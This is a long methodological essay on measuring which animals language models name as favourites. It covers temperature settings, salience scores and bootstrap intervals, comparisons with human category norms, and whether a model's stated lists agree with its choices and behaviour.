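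At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding. In principle, every run then gives the same list, so every animal on the list has the same frequency. In a five-item list, the Smith's S scores are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, whichever animals they are.

Salience scores from greedy runs don't measure how strongly the model favours each animal. Suppose the model gives *octopus* a probability of 0.34 as the first token of the list and *dog* 0.33. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so octopus would come first in every run, and repeating the run a hundred times would add no information.

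Models that run on a company's servers can still give answers that vary between runs at temperature 0. Dai and Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at this setting by giving it longer and longer sequences until it lost count. Five attempts gave limits of 370, 424, 407, 370 and 370 items. Its answers agreed with one another no more often than those of models that allowed no temperature control. This variation doesn't restore the information lost at temperature 0, because it may not follow the model's probabilities at temperature 1.

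### Variety and typicality

The best evidence on how temperature affects what models name comes from word associations. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three models 490 cue words and asked for the first three words that came to mind. They ran each cue 100 times at each of four temperatures and analysed the first word of each reply.

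They measured variety as the number of different first words per cue. They measured typicality using earlier data from people who had responded to the same cues. To score a word, they took the share of people who gave it, subtracted the average share for all the words people gave, and divided the result by the standard deviation of those shares. A model's typicality is the average score of its answers, so it is high when the model gives words that many people also gave.

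| Model | Measure | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | different words | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| | typicality | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | different words | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| | typicality | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | different words | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| | typicality | 2.60 | 2.56 | 2.52 | 2.47 |

As temperature rose, all three models' responses became more varied and less typical. The extra words were mostly ones that few people give. The size of the effect differed greatly between models, though. At temperature 1, Mistral gave 17 different words for the cue *beach*, Llama gave four and Qwen gave only one, *sand*. Even at temperature 2, Qwen gave fewer than three different words per cue on average.

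Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that Qwen behaves like one prototypical participant, while the smaller models look more like a group of individuals. In a study of favourites, the same temperature therefore doesn't give different models the same amount of variety. Raising the temperature is also a poor way to simulate a group of respondents with one model, because the added answers become less typical of people.

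The prompts were neutral, and the models are much smaller and older than the leading ones of 2026. The results could differ when a model is asked for its favourites. An evaluative question might make its answers more or less concentrated to begin with.

The study also shows why researchers need to report the temperature. Abramski and colleagues did not state the setting for their word associations. Rodriguez and colleagues asked for it without success, and their trials suggested that it was probably not 1, so they had to collect new data.

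### Settings that have no effect

A model may not run at the temperature a researcher requests. Parikh repeated the one-word census at temperature 0 and checked whether each model's answers became less varied. Answers became clearly less varied on only 58 of the 105 routes (the connections used to reach the models). The other 47 included the routes to every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

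The companies' rules explain much of this. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that only the default value of 1 is supported. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets any other temperature. But OpenRouter, the service Parikh used to reach the models, says it ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher using that service could therefore request temperature 0, receive normal replies and wrongly report the results as greedy.

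Dai and Fan found no working temperature control in 33 of their 205 models. Twenty-seven were OpenAI models, five were recent Claude models and one was from Google. They list Claude Opus 5 as accepting the setting but ignoring it, which conflicts with Anthropic's guide. The discrepancy may come from how a request reaches the model.

The evidence is mixed on whether temperature affects older Claude models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that the temperature setting affects Claude's output when it isn't reasoning, as it does for several models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral. Parikh's test found no effect in any Claude model, possibly because some of them already gave nearly the same answer in every run, so a lower temperature had little variety left to remove.

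To test whether a route applies the temperature setting, a researcher can choose a question on which the model's answers vary and ask it 200 times at each of two temperatures. Suppose three one-token answers have shares of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. The formula predicts that the top answer's share will rise to about 78% at temperature 0.5, a difference that would be easy to detect with 200 runs. If the share stays near 60%, the route is probably not applying the setting.

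### Which models changed most

Models with light post-training or training for a persona showed the largest changes at temperature 0 on Parikh's scale of unusualness, where one extra bit means answers are half as common.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 0.94 | −2.11 |
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 3.32 | −1.98 |

The change for WizardLM-2 differs slightly because of rounding. Its typical answer went from about an eighth of the other models' answers to about half, and it became the most conventional of the 105 models. Hermes 4 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 also became more conventional, by 1.85 and 1.20 bits. Phi-4 was still the most unusual model.

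WizardLM-2's most likely answers are therefore conventional, but it often samples others. A study of its favourite animals might find an ordinary choice at temperature 0 and a wide range at temperature 1. Both results are valid, since temperature 0 shows the model's most likely answer and temperature 1 shows how much probability it gives to alternatives.

If a route ignores the temperature setting, a researcher can still separate the two by looking at the most frequent answer. Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category, and WizardLM-2's score dropped from 3.04 to 1.95 bits with no change in temperature. The model ranking on this measure correlated at 0.90 with the original ranking. With eight runs per category, however, the most frequent answer is uncertain when two answers are close in frequency.

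### Reasoning

Reasoning can have a similar effect to a lower temperature. In the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, Parikh found an average score of 1.54 bits with default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off. This means a typical answer made up about 34% of the other models' answers with default settings and about 23% without reasoning.

The census doesn't show why. A model that writes out several candidates may choose the one that seems the safest example of the category. If so, the effect could be weaker for favourites, where no answer is safer than another, or it could push models towards animals that people often name as favourites. Nobody seems to have tested this.

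Defaults can also change between versions. According to Anthropic, reasoning is off by default in Claude Opus 4.8 and on by default in Claude Opus 5. A researcher who sent the same request to both with default settings and found different favourites couldn't tell whether the new model or the new default was responsible. Running both models with reasoning off would separate the two explanations. Anthropic allows this on Claude Opus 5 if the effort setting is "high" or lower.

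### Intervals for salience scores

Even with every setting fixed, a score from 100 runs will differ from a score from the next 100. Major-Smith and Purzycki recommend estimating this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the collected lists as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them. Their free function, *SalienceBoot*, takes these steps:

1. Start with a table that has a row for each list and a column for each item, containing the item scores and a zero wherever an item is absent.
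2. Draw as many scores from an item's column as there are lists, at random, allowing the same score to come up more than once.
3. Average them to get a new value of Smith's S.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the values is the interval.

In the worked example with five lists, octopus's S of 0.91 has a bootstrap interval from 0.81 to 1.00, while crow and dolphin both have intervals from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Bootstrap intervals from so few lists are unreliable.

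To compare two animals, the researcher should resample whole lists and calculate the difference each time. The published function resamples each item's scores separately, which works for one item but ignores how one animal's place in a list limits where the others can appear. For crow and dolphin, resampling whole lists gives a difference close to zero, with an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.3. Sutrop's index also requires resampling whole lists, because the researcher has to recalculate both frequency and mean position in every sample.

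The bootstrap fails when the runs are unanimous. If octopus comes first in all 100 lists, every resample gives a score of exactly 1, and the interval has no width. But a model with a 97% chance of putting octopus first in each list would still do so in all 100 about one time in 20, so it is more accurate to report that the chance is probably at least 97%. Similarly, an animal that never appears in 100 lists could still have up to about a 3% chance of appearing in any one list.

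An item score's standard deviation can't be much more than 0.5, so researchers can plan the number of runs. The interval extends at most about 0.10 on either side of S with 100 lists and at most 0.05 with 400. Halving it again would take 1,600 lists.

### What an interval from runs leaves out

A bootstrap that resamples runs measures only the variation between runs. If every run used the same question, the interval doesn't reflect how the score would change with another wording. If the runs used several wordings, resampling them as one pool makes the interval too narrow for conclusions meant to hold across wordings.

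*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. According to the paper, this mistake is hard to notice because the estimate itself doesn't change.

In the earlier invented example, octopus scored between 0.25 and 0.90 under four wordings, with an average of 0.70. Suppose each wording had 250 runs. Resampling the 1,000 lists as a single group would give an interval within about 0.03 of the average, but that interval would apply only to these four wordings. Resampling the wordings instead, and keeping each one's runs together, would give an interval from about 0.40 to 0.88, which applies to other wordings the researcher might have used.

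Four wordings are too few to give a trustworthy interval when the researcher resamples wordings, which is another reason to spread the runs over many paraphrases. In a study of many models, the researcher can use the same method by resampling models and keeping each model's lists together.

An interval can also miss changes over time, since all the runs may come from a single afternoon and a company can later change how it runs the model. Parikh compared answers from July 2026 with answers from September and October for 41 models, and found that the overall distributions differed about as much as two random halves of the same data do. The top answer changed in only two of 31 categories, including insects, where butterfly replaced ant. This suggests that models as a group were fairly stable over that period, but a single model could change more. Collecting the runs over several days would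 at least show whether a score is stable for that long.

### A default for studies of favourites

Temperature 1 is the best default. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because the exponent in the formula is then 1. Rodriguez and colleagues used it as their default because it probably matches the setting in training. Some companies allow no other value, so it is also the easiest to keep constant across models. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that Google recommends 1.0 for its Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may make them worse at complex tasks.

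*Beyond Marginal Distributions* states that no temperature is naturally correct, and uses 0.9. Its goal was for models to reproduce the spread of people's answers, which gave a reason to adjust the temperature to improve the match. A study of what a model itself tends to name has no such target, so adjusting the temperature would only change the scores.

Other sampling settings should stay at their defaults too. One of them, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With the example's shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a top-p of 0.9 would keep octopus and dog but remove dolphin, which would then score zero as if the model never favoured it.

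Where the provider allows it, the researcher should repeat the study at a lower and a higher temperature, such as 0.5 and 1.5. This shows whether the order of the top animals depends on temperature, which the formula doesn't rule out for lists or for names of several tokens. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) notes that most providers allow values from 0 to 2 but that Claude models stop at 1. It also reports excluding many replies at 2.0 because they strayed too far from the requested format. The researcher should therefore report the number of usable lists at each temperature.

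The researcher should fix the number of runs in advance, since stopping as soon as octopus ranks first would bias the result towards octopus. For readers to judge a result such as "octopus, S = 0.71, 95% interval 0.64 to 0.77, from 50 wordings with 20 runs each at temperature 1", the report should also give the model version, the dates and whether the interval comes from resampling runs or wordings.

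## Comparing a model's lists with people's lists

Lists from people who answered the same question provide a baseline for judging whether a model's answers are unusual. For example, a model might put octopus at the top of its list of favourite animals. It may be repeating a common answer if people name octopus just as often. If they hardly ever name it, its popularity among people can't explain the model's choice. A match wouldn't rule out a preference, since many people sincerely like the most popular animal.

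No such baseline seems to exist for favourites. Psychologists and anthropologists have collected thousands of lists from people, but nearly all are neutral lists. Researchers have therefore compared models with people on neutral questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about favourites.

### The human lists that already exist

Category norms are published tables of how often people name each member of a category, such as fruits or carpenter's tools. The most widely used set, published by William Battig and William Montague in 1969, covers 56 categories. Kantner and Lindsay (2014), who compiled Canadian norms, counted more than 2,500 citations of it. They explain that researchers repeated the work in Belgium, China, Israel and New Zealand because answers vary between cultures.

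In 2004 James Van Overschelde, Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky updated the American norms with answers from more than 700 people. Most of the earlier American respondents had been young. *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States* (Castro, Curley and Hertzog, 2021) covered 70 categories with 246 young, middle-aged and older adults.

The norms best suited to a salience index are in *Category Norms as a Function of Culture and Age* (Yoon, Feinberg and colleagues, 2004). The study asked 416 adults in the United States and China to write down five members of each of 105 categories, in the order they came to mind. A researcher could calculate both Smith's S and Sutrop's index from these ordered lists and ask a model for five items in the same way.

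Other researchers set a time limit. The SNAFU database includes lists of animals that 82 people produced in three minutes. Banks, Wingfield and Connell (2021), in *Linguistic Distributional Knowledge and Sensorimotor Grounding both Contribute to Semantic Category Production*, had 60 native English speakers name category members aloud for up to a minute, with 20 people for each of 117 categories. They left out answers that only one person gave, which removed 22% of the responses, so their raw data are a better starting point for measuring how varied people's answers are.

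Anthropologists' lists, such as the Tuscan colour terms, also preserve the order of every item. Word-association norms are less suitable because someone who reads "dog" may answer "bone", which isn't a kind of dog. De Deyne and Storms (2008) collected associations to 1,424 Dutch words and compared them with answers from a version of the task in which people had to stay within a category.

None of these researchers asked for favourites, so comparing their data with a model's favourites list would confuse the difference between people and models with the difference between the two questions. In the earlier invented example, octopus scored 0.02 on a model's neutral list and 0.80 on its favourites list. The 0.80 would look extraordinary next to a neutral human score of 0.01, even if octopus would also have scored 0.80 when people were asked for their favourites.

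Banks and colleagues also found that typicality was often the strongest predictor of what people listed, so the norms are a poor guide to what people like. Morris and colleagues' dinner experiment comes closer, but it didn't ask for favourites either. Researchers who want people's favourites from an open question, in the order people gave them, will probably have to collect the data themselves.

### First answers in the one-word census

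The 2004 American norms include the share of people who named each item first. Parikh compared the one-word census with these shares in the 20 categories the two had in common. Six of these categories had different wording in the norms, such as "a carpenter's tool" instead of "a tool". For those six, Parikh prompted 44 models with the norms' exact wording.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
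| Average share of the top answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Average number of answers with a share above 5% | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Average share of the top answer, 14 categories, one vote per model | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers, 14 categories, one vote per model | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. Oak, for example, made up 95% of the trees that models named but only 31% of people's first answers. Models rarely gave some answers that were common among people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers. Tomato was the first vegetable named by 11% of people but made up only 0.2% of the models' answers, though models may have left it out because it is botanically a fruit.

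One of the two exceptions was tiny. Doctor made up 33% of the occupations people named and 32% of those models named. The other exception was countries. The people were all in the United States, and two thirds of them named it first. Models named it first only twice in 820 answers and mostly chose Japan, France or Canada. People who name their own country are answering from their circumstances, and a model has no home country. Favourites could show a similar difference, for example in animals, since many people live with a dog or a cat.

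The lower half of the table makes the comparison fairer. In the upper half, each person gave one first answer but a model could answer eight times, so the pooled figures mix variation within models with variation between them. Parikh therefore counted only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with a full set of human answers. People's answers were then about four times as varied as the models', measured by the effective number of answers, which is roughly how many equally popular answers would produce the same spread.

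With one vote per model, models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. But 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given. The models mostly chose ordinary human answers, but not the ones that people gave most often. A model's favourite animal, for example, could be one that some people name but few put first.

Parikh points out that this is not a matched experiment. The people listed as many items as they could, and the comparison uses only their first, while the models knew they had to give a single word. Someone about to name ten trees has little reason to worry about which comes first. The 20 categories also favour obvious answers, since the models' top answer averaged 69% in them, compared with a median of 58% across all 96. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and Parikh expects that a broader group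 would have given more varied answers. That would widen the gap in concentration, but it could move people's top answers towards or away from the models'.

### Longer lists

Pedrotti and colleagues ranked the items in the Italian lists from people and models by availability score and counted how many of the top items matched. For the best of the eight models, Mistral's NeMo 12B, the top item matched people's in 25% of the categories, and 24% of the top five items matched.

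Some of the lists were more alike than these averages suggest. People's top five dogs were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. NeMo's were the German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, labrador and Siberian husky, so three of the five matched. In other categories, the models made things up. Even for the most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, 18% of the items, including a "red California fir", never occurred in a large collection of Italian text. Leading models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with them.

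This study has an advantage over the census because the models could not have learned the answers. Pedrotti and colleagues collected their human lists in 2023 and hadn't released them when they tested the models. The American norms have been in print for decades, so a model may have seen them in training.

A model's list can also differ from people's lists in how it moves from one item to the next. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared the 82 people's animal lists in the SNAFU database with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told each model to play a person with one of 30 occupations before it listed animals, and repeated this at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. To keep the lengths comparable, they drew a target length for each model's list from the lengths of the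 people's lists.

They then used an embedding, which represents text as a point in space so that similar meanings lie close together. From these points they calculated three measures:

- the size of the step that each new animal adds to the list so far;
- how unpredictably large and small steps follow one another;
- how far the animals lie, on average, from the centre of the whole list.

People scored higher than all three models on every measure. They made bigger jumps in a less regular pattern and covered a wider range of animals. The models' lists stayed among similar animals. Such clustering could distort the scores on favourites lists too.

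Changing the temperature improved the match with people's lists on one measure at a time. Claude was closest to people in the size and pattern of its steps at 0.75 and 0.9, but it matched their range only at 0.6. GPT-4o's range was too narrow at every temperature. Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no setting reproduced all three human results, although Gemini seems to have come close at 0.6. A match means only that the test detected no reliable difference, and with 30 lists per setting it could easily have missed a small one.

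The result also depends on the measure. Earlier studies built networks linking animals that occur in the same lists, and found that models' animals were more scattered than people's. Paris-Colombo and colleagues expected to confirm this but found the opposite. They also gave the models, but not the people, an occupation to play, so they weren't comparing people's lists with the models' default lists.

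### Whether personas or mixed models restore human variety

Researchers without a human baseline might try to imitate one by giving a model different personas or by combining several models. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* tested both methods on a different task, in which 106 people had a minute to say words beginning with F. For each person, the researchers prompted every model with that person's age, education and number of correct words, and told it to answer as that person.

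The people produced 476 different words, 201 of which were each given by only one person. Among the models that kept to the requested lengths, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most, with 226 words from the same 106 profiles. Newer Claude models produced fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 110. Giving the models real personal details therefore didn't make their lists as varied as people's. The researchers ran no version without personas, so they can't tell whether the details helped at all.

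To test mixtures of models, the researchers picked a random model's answer for each of the 106 people and repeated this 1,000 times. The mixtures averaged 179 different words and never exceeded 214, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. Mixing didn't help because the models' vocabularies overlapped too much. For an average pair of models, 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary were also in the larger one.

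Listing words that begin with F is very different from listing favourite animals, because it depends more on spelling than on meaning. But the census found the same narrowness with categories, and the SNAFU comparison found it with animals, even with the 30 occupations. So a mixture of models answering as nurses and fishermen is unlikely to show what real nurses and fishermen would name.

### Measuring the difference between two groups

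Thompson and Zhang describe anthropological methods for comparing free lists from two groups of people. The methods compare how salient a whole domain is to each group, as well as the items within it. The example they give, from a project on perceptions of Southeast Asia, is how salient different countries are to people. Two groups may know all the same countries but differ in which ones readily come to mind. Thompson and Zhang argue that a difference in salience can support a claim of cultural difference, whether the groups are nations, genders or academic disciplines.

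The simplest way to compare a single item is to subtract one group's Smith's S from the other's. If octopus scores 0.80 for a model and 0.06 for people, the difference is 0.74. Major-Smith and Purzycki extend their uncertainty intervals to such differences.

Comparing whole rankings is harder because, as Yoon and colleagues explain, an ordinary correlation can mislead. Two groups that name the same ten items in opposite orders have a correlation of −1, while two groups with no items in common can have one near zero, even though the second pair disagrees more. The correlation also depends on how many rare items the researcher includes, because many of them in the same order can push it towards 1.

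Their alternative, the Hellinger affinity, compares the probability that each group gives to every item:

affinity = Σ √(p × q)

Here p is an item's probability in one group and q its probability in the other. The affinity is 1 when the groups have identical probabilities for every item and 0 when they share no items. For musical instruments, younger and older Americans had an affinity of 0.96, so age made very little difference.

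Suppose a model puts octopus first in 60% of its lists of favourite animals, dog in 30% and dolphin in 10%. Among people, dog comes first in 50% of lists, cat in 30%, horse in 10%, and octopus and dolphin in 5% each. The affinity is √(0.6 × 0.05) + √(0.3 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.05), which is 0.63. Cat and horse add nothing because the model never puts them first.

Counting only first places can miss part of an ordering, as Yoon and colleagues found with metals. Iron opened 18% of the older Chinese respondents' lists and silver opened none, but silver was nearly always above iron when both appeared. Gold usually came first, and silver often came second. To use the whole list, they estimated each item's probability by treating a list as a series of draws, with each item removed from the pool once it is named. If hearts has a probability of 0.4 and spades 0.3, the chance of naming hearts and then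 spades is 0.4 × 0.3/0.6, or 0.20.

That method assumes that naming one item doesn't make related items more likely. Leckie and colleagues found clusters in models' lists of animals, which suggests the assumption is often false. It would be safer to report the affinity for first places alongside the difference in Smith's S for each leading animal, and check whether the two agree.

### One person or a population

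If dog scores 0.9 over one model's runs and 0.5 over a group of people, the model may still be no fonder of dogs than many of those people are. Half of them might always list dog first while the rest never mention it, and the model's lists could resemble those of anyone in the first half.

A hundred runs of a model are most like one person answering a hundred times and forgetting each answer before giving the next, which nobody can arrange. Rodriguez and colleagues found with word associations that some models repeat themselves, as a person with settled tastes might. In the census, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 1.2 different answers per category in eight runs, while Phi-4 averaged about five.

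A population of people is the right comparison for questions about a model's effect on its users. To find out whether parents hear fewer baby names from a model than from their friends, a researcher can reasonably compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers, even though one model isn't a population. Asking several models may not add much variety. Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants draws three samples from nearly the same distribution.

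A researcher can test whether a model's taste is unusual by treating the model as one more respondent and comparing its usual answer with people's. Parikh's scale of unusualness would work for this, with people in place of the other models. If 3% of people named octopus as their favourite animal, the answer would score −log₂(0.03), or about 5.1 bits. The researcher would then score each person's answer the same way. People's favourites may vary so much that many of their answers also score 5 bits or more, in which case octopus would be an ordinary answer for an individual.

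We would still need to explain why models agree. Three of the four chatbots Schwitzgebel tested chose octopus in all ten runs. If 3% of people choose octopus, the chance that three random people all choose it is 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000. Models have much more in common than strangers do, so this calculation doesn't show how surprising their agreement is. But it does suggest that the models' agreement matters more than their choice of octopus.

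### A matched comparison

A fair comparison needs neutral lists and favourites lists from both the model and people. The figures in this invented example are Smith's S for five-item lists, and the model's scores are the ones used earlier.

| Animal | Respondents | Neutral list | Favourites list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| octopus | model | 0.02 | 0.80 | +0.78 |
| octopus | people | 0.01 | 0.06 | +0.05 |
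| dog | model | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| dog | people | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Adding the word "favourite" raises the salience of octopus by 0.78 for the model but by only 0.05 for people. The model's result therefore comes from asking about favourites, not from how it lists animals in general, and people don't usually answer that question the same way. Each person should make only one of the lists, chosen at random, because making a neutral list first could influence their favourites. The equivalent for the model is starting a new conversation for each run.

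People and models should also see exactly the same instructions, but a time limit is harder to match. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to 81 students and 81 fresh ChatGPT-4o chats. One task allowed three minutes per object to think of unusual uses for a shoe and a fork, but the researchers could enforce the limit only for the students. ChatGPT averaged 43.8 ideas, while the more original half of the students averaged 19.1 and the rest 12.2.

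Asking both people and models for five items avoids this problem, as long as the researcher checks that the models comply. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* reports that GPT-4 Turbo missed the number of words requested in the prompt by an average of 57.

How people answer has a smaller effect. Gravlee, Bernard and colleagues (2013), in *Mode Effects in Free-list Elicitation*, randomly assigned 318 students to answer in an interview, on paper or on a website. Some listed things that mothers do, and others listed racial and ethnic groups. All three methods identified the same salient items, but the typical list length differed. Follow-up prompts for more items removed this difference for the lists about mothers and widened it for the lists of racial and ethnic groups. Answering on a website is the closest match to how a model answers, because people type their answers and can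 see what they have already written. However, the researcher has to stop online respondents from asking a chatbot, because its answers would put models' favourites into the human baseline.

Coding rules can also create differences between lists, especially across languages. Yoon and colleagues found that Americans wrote only "jade" where Chinese respondents used at least four terms for different forms of the stone. Americans used 37 different terms for relatives, and Chinese respondents used 124. A coder who merged all the kinds of jade would make the Chinese lists look less varied than a coder who kept them apart. Yoon and colleagues merged only terms that any native speaker would consider identical, so they kept "couch" and "sofa" separate.

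Coders shouldn't know where a list came from, and this applies to people's lists too. Domanti and colleagues followed this rule when they scored originality. They mixed the answers together, removed the names and sorted the answers alphabetically before two people scored them. With favourites, coders should see only the items, since a disclaimer about being an AI would reveal the source.

One group of people isn't enough for a baseline. Winkler-Rhoades et al. (2010) compared lists of animals across cultural groups and argue that such lists are sensitive to people's experience of animals, including camping trips, zoo visits, storybooks and television. Favourites probably depend on experience at least as much. A researcher could recruit younger and older adults in two or three countries, with at least 100 people making each kind of list in each group, and calculate the affinity between every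 pair of groups and between each group and the model. If American and Chinese respondents differed from each other as much as the model differed from either, calling the model's favourites unlike people's would be misleading.

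## Whether lists agree with choices and with behaviour

Comparing a model's lists with human lists can show that its favourites are unusual, but not that the model favours them. A measure of preference should pass two tests. First, it should agree with another measure of preference, so an animal that scores high on a model's favourites lists should also win forced choices. Second, it should predict what the model does when nobody asks about preferences, such as which animals it puts in stories. So far, the evidence on both tests comes from neutral lists, ratings and forced choices.

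### What agreement would mean

If lists and choices disagree, either at least one of them measures preference poorly or the model's preferences depend on how the researcher asks. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

If lists and choices agree but neither predicts the model's other behaviour, the model may just have a settled way of answering questions about favourites. Its lists would then predict only its answers to similar questions.

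Lists and choices can also agree because they share a bias. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of the brands that models recommend, cites earlier findings that models recall things in proportion to how often those things appear in the training text. Jee and Shaw found that better-known films also tended to win forced choices. A model might therefore list dogs early and choose them over civets only because dogs appear far more often in its training text.

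A neutral list offers a way to check for this. If F is an animal's score on the favourites list, C its strength in forced choices and N its score on the neutral list, the partial correlation estimates how closely F and C agree once N is taken into account:

r(F, C given N) = (rFC − rFN × rCN) / √((1 − rFN²)(1 − rCN²))

Suppose favourites and choices correlate at 0.60. If the neutral scores correlate at 0.80 with favourites and 0.70 with choices, the partial correlation controlling for the neutral scores is 0.09, so nearly all the agreement could come from whatever drives the neutral list. If the neutral scores instead correlate at 0.30 with favourites and 0.20 with choices, the partial correlation is 0.58, and the neutral list explains very little of the agreement.

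Like subtracting the neutral score, this check can remove some genuine liking, and it misses any bias that appears only when the question mentions favourites.

### Position in a list of invented cities

The nearest existing test of agreement comes from Blumer and colleagues, who asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 fictional city names and then had four models choose between the names in pairs. The list contained runs of names on the same theme, much as people and models cluster animals. Names 66 to 69 were Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. The list later included ten ancient cities, including Rome and Athens, which are not fictional, and 18 places from the video game The Sims 4.

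Models chose the city they had listed earlier less than half the time: 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% for Gemini 3 Flash, 49% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48% for GPT-5 Mini. If they named their preferred cities first, they should have chosen the earlier city more often. The tendency reversed when position was measured within themes, with Gemini 3 Flash choosing the city that came relatively early in its own theme 56% of the time.

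These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. None of the four figures for position in the whole list was statistically significant. Blumer and colleagues also simulated choices that followed a random ranking of the cities. One random ranking gave 57% for position in the whole list, and another gave 40% for position within a theme, which is further from an even split than Gemini 3 Flash's 56%. Gemini 3 Flash was also judging a list that a different model had written.

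The themes had a clearer effect. Under nearly all 50 wordings, ancient cities, mythological places and Sims locations won more often than chance, while cities named after medieval trades and chess strategy lost more often. The three popular themes came after place 143 and the two unpopular ones between places 90 and 119, which may be why later cities seemed to do slightly better.

A salience index would have ranked these themes in the wrong order. On this single list of 200, Miner's Deep, the first of the medieval trades, would score 0.56 on Smith's S, while Rome, in place 157, would score 0.22.

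In a long list, an item's rank can depend on when its theme came up. Blumer and colleagues note that newer models sometimes divide a list of 50 into five themed groups of ten without being asked. But Gemini's list of cities was a single neutral list, and the prompt didn't ask for favourites. A model asked for its five favourite cities might well put the ones it likes most first. The result is a good reason to keep lists short, but weak evidence against favourites lists.

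### Choices when models can stay neutral

Researchers often distinguish stated preferences (what someone claims to prefer) from revealed preferences (what their choices suggest). Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, explain that the two often differ in people, partly because people state ideals or socially desirable answers. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the gap in language models depends on which answers the researcher allows.

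One study compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The stated ranking came from asking each model which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. The revealed ranking came from each model's answers to 3,000 dilemmas, such as one about an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Choosing an action counted in favour of the values that supported it. In some conditions the model had to pick a side, and in others it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended.

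| Stated question | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| must pick | must pick | varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| may stay neutral | must pick | generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| may stay neutral | may stay neutral | near zero or negative for many models |

Models often gave neutral answers, between 48% and 100% of the time on the stated questions. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings, which helps to explain both changes in the table. Dropping them from the stated questions removed comparisons in which the model had little preference and a forced answer would have been close to random. Dropping them from the dilemmas often left too little to rank. A model that stayed neutral in 99% of the dilemmas would have only 30 choices left to rank 16 values.

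The same models can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on the format. A free list resembles the stated question with neutral answers allowed, because a model can leave out an animal it has no view on. If the pattern carries over, lists should agree best with forced choices between animals the model lists regularly. This is an inference, since Mahajan and colleagues didn't use lists.

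They also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, with instructions to follow it in the dilemmas. This often made the match worse, including for all the Claude models. The dilemmas are still hypothetical questions, so the study compares two kinds of answer and provides little evidence about behaviour outside a survey.

### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated preferences affect behaviour. Their paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gives the full results of the experiments that *Do LLMs Have Desires?* summarises. They first had seven models choose between outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. The resulting scales predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the stated preferences were very consistent.

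The models then wrote essays for a competition described in the prompt, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the essay won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. The other tasks were grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged which of the two texts was better without seeing the outcomes.

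If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better texts for the outcomes they preferred. Those texts won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement, and a bigger gap between the two outcomes made no difference.

Zhou and Ackerman showed that the same tasks could detect changes in quality:

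| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "world-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

They conclude that paired choices do not identify desires that motivate a model. Readers of the post raised three objections.

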